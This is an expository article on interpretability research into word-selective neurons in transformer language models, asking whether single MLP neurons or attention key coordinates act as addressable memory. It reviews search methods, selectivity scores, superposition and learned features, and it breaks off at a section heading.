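# Word-selective neurons in language models and whether they store context as addressable memory

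## What a neuron is in a language model, and what would make it an addressable memory

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer and contain tens or hundreds of thousands of small internal units whose activity researchers can record while the model runs. Some of these units, called word-selective neurons, respond mainly to a single word or name.

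Some researchers have proposed that such a unit is a memory location, with the word as its address, from which the model retrieves facts or text associated with that word. If the proposal is right, a developer who has to remove a book or a person's details from a model would know which few places to change. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, treat knowing where a model stores information as a precondition for such removal, known as machine unlearning. But a unit can respond to a word without storing anything about it, and the term "neuron" covers two quite different parts of the network.

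### One sentence through a transformer

Given the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", a trained model should continue with "Dublin". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common words like these usually take one token each, while a rare surname may take three or four. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum. Each layer reads the sum and adds its output to it.

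A layer has two parts, and attention comes first. Attention moves information from one token to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's stream, often with 64 or 128 numbers each. The query $q$ represents what the token looks for, the key $k$ what other tokens can match it by, and the value $v$ what it passes on. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head's output at token $i$ is

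$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $W_O$ converts the result back to the length of the residual stream. If a head's query at "is" matches the key at "Ireland" well, most of the weight falls on "Ireland", and the head adds a version of that token's value vector to the stream at "is". The last position now holds information about the country.

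The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP layer, comes next and treats each token separately. Its formula is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_u n_u\,w^{\text{out}}_u,\qquad n_u=g(x\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

Each neuron $u$ has an input vector and an output vector. It compares the input vector with the stream $x$ to get one number, which the function $g$ turns into the activation $n_u$. In older models, $g$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds the results to the stream. A neuron whose input vector matches a stream carrying both "Ireland" and "capital" might push the model towards "Dublin". After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

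Most recent models, including Llama and OLMo, use a gated version of this layer. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes each neuron as having two reading vectors, $w^{\text{gate}}$ and $w^{\text{in}}$. Its activation is $\text{Swish}(x\cdot w^{\text{gate}})\cdot(x\cdot w^{\text{in}})$, where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector, $w^{\text{out}}$. Flipping the signs of both $w^{\text{in}}$ and $w^{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, so the sign of an activation means nothing on its own. A search for word-selective neurons that keeps only large positive activations will therefore miss some.

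### Two things called a neuron

Researchers use "neuron" to mean different things. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for a single dimension of any component's output. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for values that have passed through an element-wise function such as $g$. Among the studies that look for memory, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, mean the MLP neuron, a pair of vectors, one that detects and one that writes. Dinh and colleagues mean one number in the key vector of one attention head, identified by layer, head and dimension. "Key coordinate" is a clearer name for this. Their memory coefficient is the average key projection of a text's keywords at such a coordinate or at a whole head.

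An MLP neuron has its own output vector, so its activation directly affects the residual stream. A key coordinate has no output vector and only supplies one of the 64 or 128 products whose sum determines how much attention a token receives. Even if the coordinate is very large at "Ireland", it contributes almost nothing when the matching query coordinate at "is" is near zero. Anything a later token receives from "Ireland" comes from the value vector, which the head computes with different weights.

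There is a deeper difference, to do with whether the axis itself means anything. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, point out that one can rotate a head's queries and keys together without changing the model's output, since for any rotation $R$

$$(qR)(kR)^{\top}=qRR^{\top}k^{\top}=qk^{\top}$$

A query (2, 0) and a key (3, 0) have a match score of 6, and the first key coordinate seems to account for all of it. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives roughly (1.41, 1.41) and (2.12, 2.12). The score is still 6, but the two coordinates now contribute equally. The head behaves the same way under either description. Rotating the neurons in a feed-forward layer would change what the layer computes, because $g$ acts on each number separately and does not commute with a rotation. The neurons can still be reordered, since that only relabels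 them.

Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bento (2026) shows in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* that this leaves two changes that don't affect what the head computes, which are rotating the coordinates within a pair and stretching the keys while shrinking the queries to match. The head's function therefore determines the pair, but not the single coordinate or its size. Size is also arbitrary for MLP neurons, since doubling a ReLU neuron's input vector and halving its output vector doubles its activations without changing what the layer computes. But the computation itself picks out an axis for the MLP neuron, which it does not do for the key coordinate.

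Key coordinates may still be worth studying. Training may well leave a particular coordinate with a distinctive response, and an experiment could find that it matters. But evidence about MLP neurons does not transfer to key coordinates, or vice versa. Findings about a whole head are safer, because the head depends only on the product of its query and key matrices. Elhage and colleagues write attention without mentioning separate queries and keys.

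### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLP neurons store things owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and the paper proposed a role for them. The feed-forward formula looks much like the attention formula, with the stream $x$ in place of the query. Each neuron's input vector then plays the key, its output vector plays the value, and its activation is the weight that the value receives. (The paper calls this activation a "memory coefficient", which has nothing to do with the score that Dinh and colleagues later gave the same name.)

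Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the retrieved text. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. For one neuron in the fifth layer, 21 of the 25 strongest examples ended in "press", whether the sentence was about players pressing a button or someone talking to the press. This is the simplest form of word selectivity, and it seems to follow spelling more than meaning. Higher layers had more neurons for topics, such as television shows. However, three matches in 25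 is a lenient threshold, and the top 25 examples give no information about a neuron's many weaker activations.

The evidence on the values is weaker. The paper converted each output vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the one that came next in the neuron's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. In the upper layers the rate rose to only 3.5 percent, though that is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. The check is strict, and neurons in the lower layers may fail it because their outputs are in a form that only later layers convert into words. A neuron that fires on "press" in layer 5 may still write something useful, but the experiment does not show what it writes.

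Single neurons also seldom determined a layer's prediction alone. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word like "the" or "of" 60 percent of the time. The paper's conclusion that layers build predictions by adding up many small contributions is better supported than any claim that one neuron holds one memory.

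The key-value reading has nevertheless lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula, and its title compares these memories favourably with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into cleaner features. However, *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) extends the key-value description to any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. Each training step adds to the weights a product of an input and an error signal, so the trained layer is mathematically equivalent to a lookup over all its training inputs. If every such layer is a key-value memory in this sense, the description is no evidence that any particular unit is a separate, findable store.

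### Text in the weights and words in the context

A transformer can retain text in its weights or in a temporary cache, and anyone making a claim about memory needs to specify which they mean. "Dublin" appears nowhere in the prompt about Ireland, so the model must get it from its weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same between conversations. The weights also hold memorised text, passages of training data that a model can reproduce word for word. If a user writes "My sister's dog is called Biscuit" and asks for the dog's name a page later, the weights haven't changed. The model computed a key and a value for each word as it read the message and stored them in the cache. It can attend to them when the question arrives, but it loses the dog's name once the cache is gone.

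Attention computes its keys and values afresh from each input, while the feed-forward layer uses a fixed set learned in training. The two are similar enough algebraically that researchers have combined them, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* recounts, by adding a fixed set of trained keys and values to the ones that attention computes from the context. But the two stores hold different information. In the book experiments of Dinh and colleagues, for instance, a model receives 512 tokens of a novel and has to continue with the next 40. The keys at the novel's names and places are activations in the cache. The 40 tokens are not in the input, so unless the book repeats itself, they have to come from the weights. Interfering with a key can therefore show that the model's recall of the passage depends on a certain word, but not that the key stores the passage.

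### Memory by location and memory by content

In an ordinary computer, an address is a number unrelated to what is stored there. Location 4,217, for example, holds whatever a program last put there. Content-addressable memory instead compares a cue with what it holds and returns the closest match, as when a few notes bring back a tune. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, place key-value memory between these two. It matches the cue against keys and returns the values attached to them, so a system can tailor its keys to retrieval and its values to storage. The paper compares this to a book, whose index helps a reader find a subject but contains no information about it.

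Researchers identify an MLP neuron by layer and number, such as layer 2, neuron 10,941, but the model doesn't use that number to access the neuron. The neuron activates only when the residual stream at a token aligns with the neuron's input vector. A word can therefore "address" a neuron only by content, and this kind of addressing comes in degrees. Gershman and colleagues also describe a separation step that increases the differences between competing matches. The strictest version returns only the best match. Softmax in attention is less strict but still makes keys compete for a fixed total weight. A standard feed-forward layer has no such competition, which is consistent with Geva and colleagues' observation that hundreds of neurons were active at once.

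A single word is also a poor address because it can be linked to several pieces of content. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, give the example of Seattle's Space Needle. A model should retrieve "Seattle" when asked where it is and "observatory" when asked what it is for. They sketch how three neurons could produce these answers, one for the name, one for geography and one for the function of a building, with the answer depending on which two are active. This is a thought experiment, but it shows how a neuron can be perfectly selective for a name and still hold only part of what the model should retrieve for it.

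### Four tests for a storage unit

If a unit really is an addressable memory for some content, it should pass four tests:

1. **Selectivity.** The cue activates the unit, and other text does not.
2. **Suppression.** Silencing the unit removes the matching content and spares other content.
3. **Injection.** Activating the unit without the cue brings the content back.
4. **Rewriting.** Changing what the unit writes changes what the model recalls.

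Neuroscientists have long used similar tests to look for engrams, the physical traces of memories in the brain. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* requires correlation, blockade and mimicry, which correspond respectively to the tests of selectivity, suppression and injection. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* also requires that the cells change during learning. The nearest equivalent in a finished language model is rewriting, since a researcher can edit an output vector directly. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* calls cells that are merely active at the right moment an ensemble, and reserves "engram" for cells that experiments have both inhibited and reactivated.

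The feed-forward formula gives a reason to be equally strict with language models. A neuron's activation depends on the stream and its reading vectors, but not on its output vector. If the output vector of a perfectly selective "Ireland" neuron were replaced with zeros, the neuron would activate exactly as before on any given text but contribute nothing. Even an extreme selectivity score therefore measures only detection and gives no information about what the neuron writes. Detection can also serve purposes simpler than retrieval. Gerstner and Schütze compared reading and output vectors in 12 models and found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to write much the same direction that they detect, while many later ones subtract it. An early-layer neuron of this type that fires on "Ireland" may simply make "Ireland" more prominent in the stream. The comparison cannot rule out retrieval,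 however, because, as they note, a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" would show a fairly similar geometry.

A neuron can be highly active yet have little influence on a model's output. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, and picked about four MLP neurons per fact in two ways. One method took the neurons with the highest activations. The other estimated how much the probability of the right answer depended on each neuron, by raising its activation step by step from zero and adding up the effects. Setting the neurons from the second method to zero cut the right answer's probability by 29 percent on average, compared with 1.5 percent for the highly active neurons. But the highly active neurons were not selective, since they responded almost as strongly to random text as to sentences that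 stated the fact. The result is therefore evidence against using raw activation to find influential neurons, but it leaves open how much influence a selective neuron would have. The experiment also tested small groups of neurons, not single ones.

The suppression test depends on showing that silencing a neuron spares other content. In the same study, two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of their roughly four neurons on average, and two facts of different types shared almost none. Some of those neurons may have more to do with capitals in general than with Ireland, so a fair control has to include other capitals as well as other facts about Ireland. Gershman and colleagues stress that forgetting often reflects failed retrieval while the memory itself survives. Likewise, even if silencing a neuron removes only the target content, the neuron may have been needed to retrieve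 that content rather than to store it.

Injection needs its own control, because a large change to almost any unit's activation will alter a model's output somehow. Yona and colleagues look for "entity cells", the neurons that respond most stably to a named person, place or thing. They compare injecting the right cell with injecting one that belongs to a different name. If both produce the same answers, the test provides no evidence about storage.

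Only rewriting directly tests what a neuron contains, and interpreting the result depends on exactly what changes. Suppose a neuron in an early layer detects a politician's name and writes a vector meaning "this person", from which later layers work out the spouse, the party and the birthplace. It would pass the tests of selectivity, suppression and injection without holding any of those facts. If its output were replaced with the vector for someone else, all the answers should change together, as one would expect of a pointer. If the neuron stored the birthplace itself, a researcher could change that alone. Dai and colleagues made a start by editing feed-forward parameters to update single facts and erase whole relations, with side effects on other knowledge that they describe as moderate. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) used a more controlled method. It added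 new neurons to a feed-forward layer, trained only those on a set of facts, and then updated the facts through the new neurons' output vectors. This shows that neurons built for the purpose can serve as an editable store, but not that ordinary training produces such neurons.

The rewriting test does not apply to a key coordinate, because a key coordinate writes nothing. It could at most be part of an address, with the content in its head's value vectors or in later layers.

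## Finding MLP neurons that respond to a particular word

A search for an "Ireland" neuron will always produce a candidate, because one of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (14,336 in each of 32 layers) must rank first on any score. The hard part is determining whether that neuron separates "Ireland" from nearly all other text.

### The search, step by step

The researcher starts by listing the tokens that the word can become. Most tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so a common word can have four tokens, with and without a capital and with and without the space. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that some neurons respond to only some of these forms for words like "on". Some forms are also split into pieces. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard",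 which is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. A search that covers only the whole-word token will miss the split occurrences, while one that records activations at "Har" may pick up other words that begin the same way. The last piece is usually a better place to measure, because attention can have brought in information from the earlier pieces by then.

The next step is to run the model over a large corpus and record every neuron's activation at every token. Published searches have used 5 million to 100 million tokens. That is enough for a common word, but an unusual surname may not appear at all. In that case, the researcher can add text that contains the name and use the general corpus to count false alarms. The comparison text also needs near misses, which for "Ireland" would include "Iceland", "Scotland" and "Irish". Gurnee and colleagues point out that if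 a test contains only politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians.

The researcher then scores the neurons, counting large negative activations separately in gated models. Once a neuron stands out, the researcher should read examples from the whole range of its activations, not just the top. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran an automated test of how easily a unit's examples can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as features learned by a separate network when the test used only the strongest examples, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range.

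Last, the researcher fixes the neuron and its threshold and tests both on fresh text, because with so many candidates, some could match the word by luck. Suppose the search used eight sentences with the word and eight without, and every neuron fired at random on half of all sentences. Each neuron would have a one in 65,536 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about seven of Llama's 459,000 neurons would do it. Testing on sixteen new sentences would probably rule out all seven.

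### Why 90 percent recall can go with 8 percent precision

Suppose a word occurs 100 times in a million tokens. A neuron fires on 90 of these and on 0.1 percent of the other 999,900 tokens. Its recall, the share of the word's occurrences that it catches, is 90 percent. But 0.1 percent of 999,900 is about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its firings that fall on the word, is

$$\frac{90}{90+1000}\approx 8\%$$

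More than nine times out of ten when this neuron activates, it is responding to something other than the word. The F1 score, a common summary of precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.15 out of 1.

Another common score, AUROC, makes the same neuron look excellent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen occurrence of the word activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen other token, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. If the neuron is either on or off, its AUROC is the average of the fraction of the word's occurrences that turn it on (0.9) and the fraction of other tokens that leave it off (0.999), or about 0.95. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the word is, but when the word is rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits.

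Precision has the opposite weakness: it changes with the word's frequency even if the neuron's behavior does not. If the word were ten times as common and the two firing rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 8 to 47 percent. Precision also depends on how the researcher builds the test. Gurnee and colleagues' phrase tests had four negative examples for every positive one. With 100 occurrences of the word and 400 other tokens, the neuron above would produce 0.4 false alarms on average, and its precision would be over 99 percent. In ordinary text, it would have to fire on fewer than five of the other 999,900 tokens to reach even 95 percent. Gurnee and colleagues found this problem in a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 above 0.95 on their test set, but in the raw counts titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

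Looking at the neuron's strongest examples would not reveal the problem either. If the word's 90 occurrences produce the neuron's 90 largest activations, the top 20 examples will all be of that word.

### Choosing a score

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | What the strongest activations have in common | Leaves out all the weaker activations |
| Precision and recall | False alarms and misses at a chosen threshold | Precision depends on how common the word is in the test text |
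| AUROC | How well activation ranks the word above other text | Can be high when most firings are false alarms |
| Sparse probe | How well one neuron, or a few, predict the word | Depends on the choice of negative examples |
| Input weights | Which token embeddings match the neuron's input vector | Becomes approximate once other layers have changed the stream |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A sparse probe uses only a few neurons, or just one. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways to choose the neurons, averaging results over more than 100 properties and seven Pythia models. The quickest method picks the neurons whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. With one neuron, it reached an F1 of 0.832 in 0.3 seconds. A method designed to find the best choice reached 0.831 in 53 seconds,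 while a random neuron scored 0.573. The ranking method therefore matters much less than the examples. A sparse probe can leave out neurons that duplicate ones it already uses, because a second copy adds little to the prediction.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses a score that handles rare words better. It measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation $v$ disappears once one knows whether the current token is the word:

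$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid \text{other})+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid \text{word})}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens that are the word and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. For the on-off neuron in the example above, the result is about 7 percent, because most of the variation comes from the thousand false alarms.

None of these scores distinguishes a neuron that responds to one word from a neuron that responds to a topic. *TopK Language Models* (2025) addresses this with two measures of how widely a neuron's activity is spread. Token entropy is low when the activity is concentrated on a few tokens, and semantic entropy is low when the tokens that strongly activate the neuron have similar embeddings. A neuron that responds to "doctor", "nurse" and "hospital" could have low semantic entropy without being selective for any one word.

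Reading the weights avoids the need for a corpus. In Pythia models, attention and the feed-forward layer run side by side, so a neuron in the first layer receives only the current token's embedding. A researcher can feed in every embedding in the vocabulary and list the neuron's exact response to each token. In later layers, attention and earlier neurons have changed the stream, and a match with an embedding is only a hint. Gated neurons, which have two reading vectors, need another adjustment. When the gate is strongly positive, Swish has almost no effect and the activation is roughly the product of two matches, $a=x\cdot w^{\text{gate}}$ and $b=x\cdot w^{\text{in}}$. Since

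$$ab=\tfrac14\left[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\right]$$

the activation is strongly positive when the stream lines up with the sum of the two vectors and strongly negative when it lines up with their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski accordingly treat each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. The relevant comparison is between the word's embedding and these combined directions, not either reading vector alone.

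### Token detectors in the OPT models

The strictest large search is by Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is exactly zero when it is off, and the researchers did not have to choose a threshold for counting it as on.

They first selected neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of activations. For each neuron, they kept only the tokens that activated it at least 95 percent of the time they appeared. If the remaining tokens still accounted for 95 percent of its activations, the neuron counted as a token detector. The rule requires high recall for every token and high precision for the group. The neuron in the worked example would meet neither requirement.

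The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 percent of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of one word that differ in capitalisation, the leading space or the ending. The detectors are in the first half of the network, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below do not. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary.

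Larger models have more detectors. In the smaller models, their number rises over the early layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion or more parameters have many from the first layer. Larger models also have more neurons that never fire. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of neurons never fired in more than 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have relatively few simple patterns to represent, so a model with more neurons than it needs can dedicate individual neurons to some of them. They also note that an inactive neuron might respond to something too rare to appear in their data, which means that a detector for an obscure name could be counted as a neuron that never fires.

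The researchers ran a similar search for three-token sequences, allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models again had more detectors, and the number of sequences these detectors covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

Voita and colleagues converted each token detector's output vector into scores for the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were plausible next words. For over 80 percent of detectors, the output also lowered the scores of the tokens that had triggered it. A detector for "Ireland" would typically make "Ireland" less prominent in the residual stream and promote words that might follow it. This makes sense in a model whose task is to turn the current token into a prediction of the next one.

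The promoted words are likely continuations, which could be a simple kind of retrieved content but are quite different from a fact about Ireland. The evidence comes from reading the weights, and the study did not silence the detectors to see whether the predictions changed. The suppression also may not carry over to newer, gated models, where Gerstner and Schütze found that early neurons tend to reinforce what they detect.

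Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model has no permanently silent neurons, and its activations are not concentrated on a few tokens. It differs in one apparently minor detail, normalising the stream after each attention and feed-forward step instead of before. Dedicated word neurons therefore seem to depend partly on architecture, so failing to find one in a particular model is weak evidence about models in general.

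### Why a phrase may have no neuron of its own

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences. Only a small fraction are meaningful phrases, but a model still has to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. It can do so through superposition, in which a group of neurons represents a larger number of features. A feature here is any recognisable property of the input, such as being the end of "social security". The neurons involved are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

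For example, suppose each phrase activates three neurons out of a group of 100, and no two phrases activate the same three. The group can then represent up to 161,700 phrases. Any two phrases share at most two neurons, so a later layer can recognise a phrase by adding up its three activations and checking whether the total is close to three. A single neuron can't identify a phrase because it fires for thousands of them. The scheme works because only one phrase can end at a given token. If two phrases could end there, both sets of neurons would be active, and the sum might falsely indicate a third phrase.

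Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that respond to particular two-word phrases. They chose 21 phrases whose meaning differs from that of their separate words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "living room". For each phrase they collected 2,000 short passages that ended in it and 8,000 near misses, half with only the first word right and half with only the second. Many individual neurons separated a phrase from its near misses almost perfectly.

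On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on "prime factors" and on the beginning of "International Covenant". Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who read only those examples would have described it as a neuron for a German word and missed its responses to the other phrases.

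No single neuron isolated "social security", but the sum of three neurons from the same layer separated it almost perfectly from every other sequence in the data. The researchers called this the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. Two other findings support this interpretation. Single neurons predicted the phrases better than random directions in the same layer, so dividing the layer's activity by neuron is not arbitrary. Early layers also tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, which are constants added to each neuron's input. A strongly negative bias keeps a neuron off unless the match is nearly complete, so it blocks partial matches, as superposition requires.

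The finding shows how easily a search can mistake a shared neuron for a dedicated one. Some phrases may still have their own neurons, since Voita and colleagues found detectors for three-token sequences. A person's name usually takes several tokens, so it is more like "social security" than "Ireland".

Some features seem to have dedicated neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire throughout French text, and one that fires on the word "return" only in Go code. As a detector for "return" in general, that neuron would have high precision but low recall. Silencing a single French neuron in a 70-million-parameter model raised the model's prediction error on French by 8 percent on average, with almost no effect on other languages. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, silencing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2 percent, so a neuron can be just as selective in a larger model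 but affect its predictions much less.

### Neurons that recur across separately trained models

A word-selective neuron could be an accident of one training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* tested this by comparing five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. For every neuron in one copy, the researchers searched the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations of the neurons in each layer. The difference between the two results shows how much of the correlation comes from individual neurons rather than the general activity of the layer.

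Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) scored more than 0.5 above the mixed version on average, the study's threshold for a universal neuron. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4 percent in GPT-2 small. The most common type of universal neuron was the unigram neuron, which fires when the current token is a particular word or part of a word and rarely otherwise. Unigram neurons were mostly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters also had a universal neuron that fired most strongly on the letter by itself and next most strongly on tokens beginning with it.

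Training thus produces word-detecting neurons repeatedly. The study proposes that these neurons extend the embedding by adding information about a token that doesn't fit in its starting vector. This function is simpler than memory retrieval and would explain why the neurons appear so early in the network.

Many unigram neurons had near-duplicates that responded to the same word, although few had the same weights. Some differed in whether they responded to "on" as a whole word or as part of a longer one. Others may respond to different rare features that the common word hides. Silencing one neuron may have no effect while its duplicates remain active, so a negative result in a suppression test would not show that the neuron plays no role.

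*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five models trained from scratch, found that universal neurons appear early in training and that over 80 percent of them persist from one stage to the next. Ablating them raised the models' prediction error significantly, and those in the first layer had an outsized effect. The ablations show that universal neurons matter as a group, but not what any one word detector contributes.

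The comparison of GPT-2 models also found two kinds of neuron that are easy to mistake for word detectors. Some neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6, respond to the previous token, so a neuron that fires on "is" in "Ireland is" may really be responding to "Ireland". Others respond to position. Voita and colleagues found ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model. Each switches on in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover the whole input. If a word in the corpus appears mainly at the start of documents, as "Chapter" might, a position neuron could seem to detect it. Testing the word in different places, and other words where it usually stands, guards against such mistakes.

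### The word or its meaning

A neuron that detects the word "bank" may fire equally whether the word means a lender or a riverside. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that researchers often count such a neuron as polysemantic when it is only responding to one written form. They compared pairs of sentences in nine models of up to 70 billion parameters, using 407 words with more than one meaning. Neuron activity overlapped more between sentences that used the same word in different senses than between sentences that expressed the same meaning with different words. This effect was only weakly related to word frequency and not significantly related to position.

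The researchers then looked for form detectors, neurons that identify a written word regardless of sense. They scored each neuron for consistency, which falls as its activation varies more across sentences containing the word, and for specificity, the gap between its activations for that word and for others. They multiplied the two scores and took the highest-ranking neurons. In GPT-2, 67 percent of these responded almost equally to two senses of their word, and only 0.1 percent responded much more strongly to one. This kind of ranking shows what the top neurons respond to, but it cannot show that each word has a dedicated neuron, because it always yields detectors for every word, however weak they are.

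Ait Hou and Hwa also ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2. Silencing neurons that responded more strongly to one sense of a word made the model worse at predicting text that used the word in that sense. Silencing neurons that responded to the word regardless of sense had little effect on predictions for either sense. Classifiers could recognise the word with about 85 percent accuracy from any of the groups, including randomly chosen neurons. So even when a neuron responds reliably to a word, the network may be able to identify the word without it. A neuron that fires on "Jordan" may also be no more closely tied to the basketball player than to the country.

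### Single neurons and learned features

Because so many neurons are polysemantic, researchers often turn to sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activity from a large set of features. Only a few of these features are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, compared 100 random features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features clearly easier to interpret and more specific. This is strong evidence about typical neurons, but a random sample would probably miss the rare word detectors. Features also have the same problem with word forms. In Ait Hou and Hwa's tests, 18 to 36 percent of the features active for ambiguous words mixed the two senses.

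Recent work gives more support for studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could carry out a task in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of the whole feed-forward layer, which mixes the activations of separate neurons. Measuring individual neurons instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, around 200 neurons were enough to make verbs agree with their subjects almost as well as the full model did. Sets of autoencoder features were neither smaller nor more accurate.

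"Sparse" here means that a task needs few neurons, not that each neuron stands for one thing. When the researchers traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found no neuron for Dallas alone. Of the two neurons they grouped under "Dallas", one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. But one neuron in layer 23 responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, and changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. A single neuron can thus change an answer without being selective for any of the names involved.

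Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using more units, with few active at a time. Neurons did at least as well on standard probing tasks, but worse on two-word phrases. The phrase results also showed the weakness of AUROC. Across 1,500 phrases, the best neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, yet the text that activated them most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, that text contained the phrase 76 percent of the time. For neurons in Gemma 4 26B, which has many more of them because it splits its feed-forward layers into specialised groups, the figure was 20 percent.

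A learned feature can respond cleanly to a phrase without being something the model itself uses, so learned features are not necessarily a better way to look for phrases. Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies accounted for over half of all feature activity. They were also the features most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, and the only ones that closely tracked how the original layer responds to small changes in its input. The copies were much rarer in early layers, where most word detectors are. A transcoder feature for "social security" may therefore be a real combination of neurons or a product of the transcoder's training, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure which.

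Another option is to work with small groups of neurons directly. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) built features this way that were about as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders and better at steering a model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a small example of such a group in Gemma 3 4B. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. It had no neuron for "red" alone, but the red-related cases in which one of the three neurons fired formed a distinct cluster.

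## Ranking key coordinates by their response to a book's keywords

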